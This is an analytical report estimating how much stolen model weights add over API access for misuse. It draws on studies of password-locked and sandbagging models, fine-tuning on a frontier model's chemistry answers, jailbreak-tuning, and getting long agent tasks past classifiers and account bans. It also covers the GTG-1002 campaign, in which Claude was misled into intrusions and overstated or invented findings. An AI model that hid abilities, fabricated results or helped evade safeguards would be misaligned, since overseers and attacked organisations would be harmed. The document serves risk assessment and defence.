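Fine-tuning has a better record at drawing out ability that a model already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

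Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked ability on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Fine-tuning recovered less when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, however many examples the researchers used.

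Researchers can also unlock such models without training them. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal signals of 11 password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along a single direction. This recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, as much as fine-tuning does. An earlier study they cite, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), found that fine-tuning worked but simply adding a pattern to the signals failed. Le and colleagues explain the failure by showing that the lock doesn't respond until the signal passes a certain strength, which simply adding a pattern often doesn't reach.

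These methods restore ability that someone hid in a model, so they move e from below 1 to about 1. They could raise it above 1 only if frontier models had abilities that no prompt could reach. Every lock in these experiments was artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few naturally arising cases where prompting failed in this way. Anthropic saw its helpful-only model underperform, but only on a small fraction of tasks.

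Hidden ability would matter more if developers or models began to conceal it deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested ways to detect models that underperform on purpose, found that training a model to stop refusing did not bring out the ability it was hiding. A thief who only removed the refusals would miss that ability, and so would someone using a jailbreak. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task worked best, but the researchers warn that reasoning models often develop their own style of reasoning, which examples written by a different model could disrupt.

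### Learning from a stronger model

Teaching a model something new requires good examples, and a stronger model can supply them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Other people had removed the models' refusals before this training, so any gain came from better answers.

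They measured how much of the distance to a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet each model had made up:

share of gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (Claude's score − original score)

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. The results for Llama 3.3 70B depended heavily on the training data.

| What the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on | Share of gap recovered |
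|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks, or its own answers | Small or negative |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main data set | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second data set | 33.7% |
| Answers about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The last row is also measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 71.1% doesn't mean that Llama closed most of its distance to Opus 4. It does show that the same open model improves further when a better teacher comes out. Training on harmless subjects further from the target helped much less, in some cases by under 12%, so the gain didn't come only from copying the teacher's writing style.

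Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a demo system guarded by Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, on which thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced few universal jailbreaks. The system refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions. They found other harmless questions that it did answer, and fine-tuning Llama on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap. The classifiers had worked as designed, since the researchers hadn't asked for anything dangerous. To prevent this, a developer would have to block many harmless chemistry questions or check who its customers are.

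These percentages could overstate the practical help. Another AI model graded the answers, and although its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time, it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted in good answers. Missed mistakes matter because one wrong step can ruin a whole chemical procedure.

The gain came from a teacher stronger than the student, so the study doesn't show that e can be well above 1. Llama gained little or nothing from fine-tuning on its own answers. Someone who steals the world's best model has no better model to copy, so this kind of fine-tuning can do little for them. It does more for people without stolen weights, because it improves the open-weight model they already have.

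In the formula, a better open-weight model raises b and shrinks U. An attacker who recovers 38.8% of the gap between Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain only 61% as much as before from an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stealing its weights would also add less uplift. This calculation is rough because it assumes that recovering a share of the gap in test scores recovers the same share of the gap in real help.

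Someone with stolen weights can also generate unrestricted answers in any quantity and use them to train a smaller model that needs far less hardware to run. The 50.9% in the table, against 33.7% for comparable harmless data, suggests that unrestricted answers make better training material. A jailbroken API could supply some of the same material, but the attacker would have to collect thousands of dangerous answers while the developer monitored the API.

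### Reasoning models with tools and long prompts

The password experiments used small models that mostly answered in one go. Fine-tuning may add less to a strong reasoning model that can plan, use tools and read long documents, and the gpt-oss results suggest that it does. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures on the hacking tests had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for long tasks with tools, so training on a further 264 hacking puzzles had little left to improve.

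Stronger models have less room for improvement on some tasks. On the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Perfect fine-tuning could add only 11.6 points to Mythos 5's score, so for an attacker who already has Opus 4.8, e could be at most 1.15. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, so e could be at most 2. The gpt-oss experiments give no reason to expect a thief to get near 2.

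Long prompts let an API user teach the model without training it. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if a reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the ability themselves. For example, a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not count when testing whether a model can translate French. That distinction doesn't matter to an attacker. If a model can apply a specialist manual given in its prompt, fine-tuning on the manual's contents may add little.

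Browsing the web rarely helped with hacking, which depends more on trying things out than on finding a missing fact. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to browse because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. On the hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model did not browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

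Pasting dangerous material into a long prompt also gives a developer's classifiers more to detect. Someone with the weights avoids this problem, but in the formula that advantage comes from having no classifiers, so it doesn't change e.

### What limits fine-tuning

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens. Kaunismaa and colleagues' main data set had 9.7 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of a trillion. Fine-tuning on that scale can improve a model's partial knowledge of a field, but it can't teach the model a field it didn't learn in pretraining.

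Wallace and colleagues write that further pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data, might bring attackers larger gains than their own method did. But they also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that reduction in biology data. They suggest that putting the data back might therefore not give an attacker a quick gain. They didn't run that experiment.

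Good data is scarcer than computing power in the most dangerous fields. Experts have to select and check it, and Wallace and colleagues think a novice would lack the expertise to build some of their data sets. An attacker who could assemble such data probably needs the model's help less. Data sets on hacking are easier to build because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and reinforcement learning can then use the result. In biology and chemistry, a real check requires an experiment.

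Hands-on experience is the hardest kind of knowledge to turn into data. Scientists often know things about a procedure that they have never written down, such as how a material should look at a certain stage, and neither a thief nor the developer can fine-tune a model on that. OpenAI tried to measure this kind of knowledge with its troubleshooting test, which used protocols that researchers with doctorates had used themselves and that weren't available online. Both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline.

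Training a model on specialised data also costs far more than removing its refusals. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost researchers under $500. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker training a smaller model on specialised data would have a budget of at least $1 million. If the cost rises in proportion to a model's size, the same training on a model ten times as large would cost at least $10 million. A state could pay that, but most criminal groups could not, and a failed run would waste the money.

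A thief can save money by training on less data, but how much performance this loses depends on the task. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, performance on several of the eight tasks kept improving up to 10,000 training examples, while on others it stopped improving after about 500. A thief wouldn't know in advance which kind of task they had.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models without holding the weights. Customers upload training examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model and keeps it on its own servers. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse to train on harmful ones. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes a way around such checks that teaches the model to give in to jailbreaks. The researchers made a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in under an hour, including ten minutes of engineering work,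 and concluded that refusal safeguards on models open to fine-tuning are "illusory".

The customer never sees the weights, so this method gives less than theft does. The customer can train the model only in the ways the developer offers, and the developer can still screen the answers. But stealing the weights can add little for someone who mainly wants a model without refusals, or wants to train it on their own examples. The experiment also shows that checking training data doesn't reliably stop misuse. The method removes refusals, which doesn't count towards an e above 1, and the researchers don't claim in their conclusions that it improved the model's skills.

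OpenAI has since begun to phase out new training on its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the platform could no longer start from May 7, 2026. Since July 2, organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't begin new training either. From January 6, 2027, no organisation will be able to.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone who removed a model's refusals before the cut-off could therefore keep using it until then, unless OpenAI noticed. But GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so that customer would have a weaker model than the ones a thief would want.

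When a developer stops selling fine-tuning for a model, that model's weights become more valuable to steal, because theft is then one of the few remaining ways to fine-tune it. This doesn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, or closed models whose developers still sell fine-tuning.

### How far above 1 is e?

In the only direct public comparison, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored at most a few points higher in hacking than a version that merely didn't refuse. The gain in biology was somewhat larger but unclear. Both results are from 2025, on a model far weaker than Mythos 5. Developers have trained later models more, which probably leaves less for a thief to add, but a thief might also find better methods than OpenAI did in the weeks before a release.

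| Attacker with stolen weights | Rough e | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who only removes refusals | 0.9 to 1 | Removal costs a little ability, and there is no new training |
| Skilled team, hacking | 1 to 1.1 | Developers already train hard on related skills, and the gpt-oss gain was within the margin of error |
| Skilled team with scarce expert data and millions of dollars | 1 to 1.3 | The model may lack some specialised knowledge, but nobody has measured the gain on a frontier model |

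These ranges are judgements that assume the stolen model is well ahead of anything else the attacker can use. If it is only slightly ahead, the same gain in points gives a larger e. The ranges leave out the hardware limits that can push e below 1. The invented cases in the accounting model used an e of 1.3, the highest value the evidence supports.

For the expert team considered earlier, with r at 0.7, k at 0.9 and no interruptions, the jailbroken API yields 0.63 U. If e is 1.1, the weights add 0.47 U. Fine-tuning contributes 0.10 U of that, or about a fifth, and the rest comes from not having to find a jailbreak and not having the jailbreak reduce the model's ability. Against a service with weak safeguards, the API yields 0.81 U and the weights add 0.29 U, about a third of it from fine-tuning.

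## What do unlimited attempts add?

Someone with stolen weights can give the model the same task hundreds of times and keep whichever result works, a method called repeated sampling. The results differ because the software picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. In the accounting model, any help that comes only from the number of attempts counts towards e.

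If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

S(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

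Repetition helps most with tasks the model can do occasionally. If the model nearly always succeeds, one attempt is enough, and if it almost never does, even 1,000 attempts will probably fail. If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs roughly 2.3/p attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, or about 115 when p is 2%.

The formula is only right if the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one succeeded.

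### When every attempt fails for the same reason

A model that lacks a fact the task requires will fail no matter how many times it tries. Suppose a model solves 2% of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 2% chance of solving each task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87. If it always solves the same two tasks and can't do the other 98, 100 attempts at each will still solve only two.

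In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and others (2024) gave an open-weight model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real programming problems, with automated tests to check each fix. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance, five attempts would have been enough to solve 58%. The model needed 250 because its chances varied so much from problem to problem.

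An average benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker would gain by retrying one particular task. Repeated runs against the same target are better evidence, and AISI's simulated networks provide some.

### When the attacker can't tell which attempt worked

Someone writing an exploit can automatically test each version on their own copy of the software and learn within seconds whether it works. They can easily discard 99 failures and keep the one success. Searching code for flaws is similar, as long as a program can confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

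The only way to fully check a laboratory protocol is to carry it out, which takes materials, trained people and often weeks. Suppose a model writes a correct protocol 2% of the time and an attacker generates 100 protocols. The chance that at least one is correct is 87%. But if the attacker can test only three, picked at random, the chance of success is about 6%, the same as if they had generated only three. The n in the formula is therefore the number of attempts the attacker can check, which may be very small in a laboratory.

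The attacker could use a cheaper and less reliable check to decide which protocols to test. Suppose the check passes a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The chance that an answer which passes is correct is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

| Who or what does the checking (invented cases) | a | b | Chance that an answer which passes is correct, with p at 2% |
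|---|---|---|---|
| A good expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16% |
| A checker that misses half of the wrong answers | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| A novice who does little better than guess | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3% |

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so generating more protocols gives the attacker more that pass the check but doesn't make a passing protocol more likely to be correct. The AI grader in the chemistry experiments with Llama roughly matched the middle case. An attacker without expertise who asks another model to choose the best protocol may therefore gain very little.

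Attackers could also pick the answer that the model gives most often. This works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 2%. Brown and others tried this method on mathematics problems. With 10,000 attempts, the models produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the problems, but the accuracy of the most common answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. The method is harder to use on long answers such as protocols, because two correct ones seldom have the same wording.

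Hacking doesn't always allow unlimited retries either. Attackers can test an exploit on their own machine without alerting anyone, but a failed attack on a live network can alert its defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on individual network-attack challenges and 52% on challenges about evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, three tries at 52% would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Against a real defender they wouldn't be independent, because one detected attempt might get the attacker shut out before the next.

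### Returns to a larger token budget

Attackers can also give each attempt more tokens, which takes no extra skill and gives the model longer to explore and recover from mistakes. AISI researchers measured the effect in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026). They used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, and a shorter attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and the gains hadn't levelled off at the largest budget.

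Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. If a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, then on the same trend it would need a billion tokens to complete 22 and ten billion to complete 28. A large budget can therefore make up for a modest lack of ability, but making up for a large one soon becomes too expensive.

Newer models did much better on the same network. AISI's counts of complete attacks give a rough estimate of p for each model, which the formula converts into the number of attempts an attacker would need.

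| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, as Digital Watch reported | 2 of 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, in a later report | 3 of 10 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 |

The last three counts come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which also reports that the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries.

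Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so an attacker using GPT-5.5 might need three attempts or about 90. A well-funded group could make even 90 attempts, provided that nobody is watching the target network. An attacker who could already get a complete attack from GPT-5.5 by retrying would gain less from a stronger model than the difference between 2 in 10 and 6 in 10 suggests.

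### The Zero Energy test

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulated a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike earlier AISI networks, had no deliberate weakness for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

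Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test, Zero Energy. On December 1, AISI announced that two had, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. AISI told them the goal but gave no hints. They had to take control of the research domain and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of its administrator's password. Checking this takes very little effort, because it only requires comparing the recovered string with the real one.

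| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

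Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

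GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even at that rate, two attempts would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. A thief with the model's weights would therefore gain almost nothing on this network from hundreds of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is the opposite case. It did not succeed, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

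### How much the caveats matter

The network was less secure than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI treats this as a position of "assumed compromise", in which an attacker is already inside the network. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether a model could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

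AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems had no security patches from September 2026 or later. These choices made the target easier to attack, which may help explain why Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two groups probably also meant different things by "hardened".

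Other differences from a real company could make the simulated network easier or harder to attack. It was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so an attacker would find fewer ways in but would also have less to search through. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own.

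Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to respond to alarms, which is the omission that matters most to an attacker's chances. Haigh said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give such a team a lot of time to notice the attack.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a public user of GPT-6.2 Astra could do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for broader access. But a thief who had removed the model's refusals would be in much the same position as AISI's testers, so Zero Energy is better evidence about stolen weights than about a jailbroken API. In both cases, a real attacker would still have to get into the target and avoid or outpace its defenders, a caution Mathur quotes from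 AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on them, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This affects the comparison with stolen weights, because an expert using a jailbroken API could also guide the model and pay for more tokens.

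### Is volume scarce on an API?

Developers commonly limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute and how much they can spend per month, and raise both limits for customers who pay more. These limits wouldn't greatly slow an attack like the one on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 79,000 tokens a minute, so a customer with a limit of 1 million tokens a minute could do 12 runs at once and finish 100 in under a week. At the median cost, which Diario TI says AISI calculated from public API prices, 100 runs would cost about $17,000.

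A thief may well have less volume than that. A single server can run only a limited number of copies of the task at once, while a large developer has far more servers and can rent out part of them for an afternoon. For an attacker with a few thousand dollars, the API is probably the cheaper source of volume, as long as the developer doesn't interfere.

But every attempt on an API gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability q. The attacker then succeeds before the ban with probability

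s = p / (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q))

An attacker with several accounts that the developer can't link has a higher chance of success, given by the repeated-sampling formula with s in place of p. The next table uses a p of 2% and invented values of q.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends in a ban (q) | Success with one account | Success with ten unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% in the end | 100% in the end |
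| 1% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 84% |
| 50% | 4% | 33% |

Bans therefore restrict volume much more than rate limits or prices do, but only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts. Identity checks make this harder, and so does tracing accounts that share a payment method or a style of request. A criminal group that buys hijacked accounts may still have plenty of them.

Developers can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker's early failures can therefore lower p for later attempts, so the attempts are no longer independent. For someone holding the weights, p stays the same however many attempts fail.

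### Repetition against the safeguards

Repeated sampling also helps an API user get past the safeguards, which raises r. Hughes and others (2024) found that the chance of getting past a model's refusals rose steadily with the number of attempts on every model they tested.

Safety classifiers are harder to beat by volume alone. In Anthropic's bug bounty for the final version of its classifiers, 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk vulnerability. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 10,000 more would have about a 5% chance of producing another, and most would leave blocked requests on record. But the experts who beat such systems learned from their failures, so their later attempts were better than their earlier ones.

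### How much of the volume only a thief can get

Extra attempts add uplift only if an API user couldn't have made them. In the invented cases below, an API user can make 50 attempts before losing access, while a thief can make 500.

| Task | p | API user | Thief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check, model usually succeeds | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% | About 0 |
| Cheap check, model sometimes succeeds | 20% | Over 99% | Over 99% | About 0 |
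| Cheap check, model rarely succeeds | 2% | 64% | Over 99% | 36 points |
| Cheap check, model almost never succeeds | 0.05% | 2% | 22% | 20 points |
| No cheap check, both can test three answers | 2% | 6% | 6% | 0 |

The thief's advantage is large only for a fairly narrow set of tasks, those that the model seldom gets right and whose results are easy to check. Finding new flaws in well-tested software is probably one of them, because an attacker can search offline for as long as they like and needs to succeed only once. Weapons work that depends on a laboratory mostly falls outside this set.

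Making many attempts also helps an attacker who doesn't care which target they break into. With 1,000 organisations to attack and a 2% chance against each, they can expect to break into about 20, even if retrying against any one of them wouldn't work. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks used known weaknesses, and the AI tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers any ability that ordinary criminals lacked.

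Attackers who want to make this many attempts don't need to steal a frontier model, because they can already run an open-weight one without limits. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate, based on AISI's reporting, that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months and will probably have abilities like Astra's during 2027. After that, anyone with enough hardware could make unlimited attempts with a model as capable as Astra, and a stolen copy of today's model would offer no further advantage.

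## Can a jailbreak last through a long task done by an AI agent?

A jailbreak for a single question has to work only once. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. It sends a new request at every step, and any of those requests can trigger a classifier. In the accounting model, c is the chance that the task finishes before a classifier or an account ban stops it.

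The simplest estimate treats every step alike. If the safeguards block each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single block ends the task, then a task of n steps finishes with probability

c = (1 − p)^n

| Chance of a block at each step (p) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Over 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 1% |
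| 5% | 60% | Under 1% | Almost 0 |

A classifier that misses 99 of every 100 harmful requests would be nearly useless against single questions, but by this formula it would stop more than 99% of 500-step tasks. If it missed 999 of every 1,000, most 500-step tasks would finish. The estimate therefore changes greatly with differences in p that would look negligible in an ordinary jailbreak test.

### Retries, bans and harmless-looking steps

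A blocked step doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can rephrase the step and try again. If the two tries are independent, the step fails only when the safeguards block both. When the chance of a block on each try, p, is 1%, that happens on average once in 10,000 steps, so a 500-step task finishes about 95% of the time.

Retries are seldom independent, though. A classifier that blocked a step because of what the step does will often block a reworded version too. The developer can also count the blocks and close the account. If each step has a 1% chance of being blocked, a 500-step task will trigger about five blocks.

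| What follows a block, in a 500-step task | c if p is 0.1% | c if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | 61% | Under 1% |
| One retry, independent of the first try | Over 99% | 95% |
| One retry, which fails half the time | 78% | 8% |
| Unlimited independent retries, but the tenth block closes the account | Over 99% | 97% |
| Unlimited independent retries, but the third block closes the account | 99% | 12% |

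The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to trigger a block. Most steps in a network intrusion, such as listing files or repairing a broken script, look like ordinary system administration. If only 20 of the 500 steps look suspicious, and the classifier blocks 1% of those and none of the others, c is 82%. In that case n should count only the suspicious-looking steps, and an attacker can try to keep that number small.

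Blocks can also cluster by task. Suppose half of all tasks never trigger the classifier and the other half have a 2% chance of a block at each step. The average chance of a block per step is still 1%, but half the tasks finish, whereas the formula would give a completion rate under 1%.

A jailbroken model may also stay jailbroken. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, and that the model then kept offering dangerous material without further prompting. The process took a week. This is one company's account of one model, and it concerns the model's own refusals, not a separate classifier.

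### Published figures that come close to p

Developers have not published block rates per step for real long runs, but three results from tests described earlier give a rough idea of the range.

| Source of the figure | Rough p | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused by Anthropic's final 2025 classifiers | 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| Fable 5 on ExploitBench, with no attempt to hide the purpose | 3.7% | 47% | 2% | Almost 0 |
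| Harmful biology prompts under the best jailbreak (BPJ), at the low end of its success rate | 8% | 19% | Under 1% | Almost 0 |

The top row is the rate at which the classifiers stopped ordinary users, so it is close to the best an attacker could hope for. The ExploitBench figure is about 1 turn in 27 because the classifiers first flagged an episode after 27 turns on average, and it assumes a constant rate. An attacker who hid the purpose would be flagged less often. The BPJ figure comes from a small set of openly harmful prompts and applies only to steps of that kind, so an attacker whose long task included only a few such steps would do much better than the row implies.

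The BPJ row still shows that a very good jailbreak for single questions can be a poor one for long tasks. If a task had 20 openly harmful steps and the jailbreak had a 75% chance of getting each one through, which is FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, the task would finish without a block about 0.3% of the time. With one independent retry per step, that rises to 28%. A jailbreak's failures are also probably concentrated on certain kinds of request, so a task that needs one of them may never finish.

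### The GTG-1002 campaign

Long misuse through an API has succeeded in real campaigns. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

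Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which at the peak came several times a second, faster than people could type them. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes.

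Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software gave the model pieces of work that each looked legitimate. This kept p low for any one step. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, and the company spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had already stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which a ban on Claude accounts would not undo.

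If a handful means four or five, about 15% of the intrusions succeeded. In that case c is at least 15% or so, because an intrusion can succeed only if nothing stops the model first. It could be far higher, since Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other attempts failed because of its safeguards and how many because the target had good defences. Some probably failed because of the model's own errors. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Someone running the same model from stolen weights would have had the same trouble.

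Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it noticed. Counting undetected campaigns would raise the estimate of c, and counting attackers who gave up after a few refusals would lower it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how typical GTG-1002 was, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but only 54 (6.5%) had used the model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The most common use was developing tools such as malware, which usually takes less time than a whole intrusion and does not involve a live target.

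GTG-1002, the most dangerous group, stood out because its software linked the steps together and let the model act on the results. Counting hostile techniques would not have singled it out, because it used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattack methods, and several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as low-risk used more. The median account used 16. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

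### Campaigns since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which lasted for weeks. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks. A Chinese-speaking group kept agents searching for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

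Single intrusions in these campaigns were much shorter than the campaigns. One ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk theft in hours. A safeguard that takes weeks to find an attacker can end a campaign without preventing most of the intrusions in it. If the developer finds attackers after T days on average, and is equally likely to find them on any day, a task that takes t days finishes first with probability

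c = e^(−t/T)

If T is three weeks, about as long as that stolen key lasted, a 15-hour run like GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would finish 97% of the time, and a month-long project would finish 24% of the time. If T were only a day, the 15-hour run would finish about half the time and the month-long project almost never. Even slow monitoring is therefore an obstacle to long projects, so faster monitoring matters most for short intrusions.

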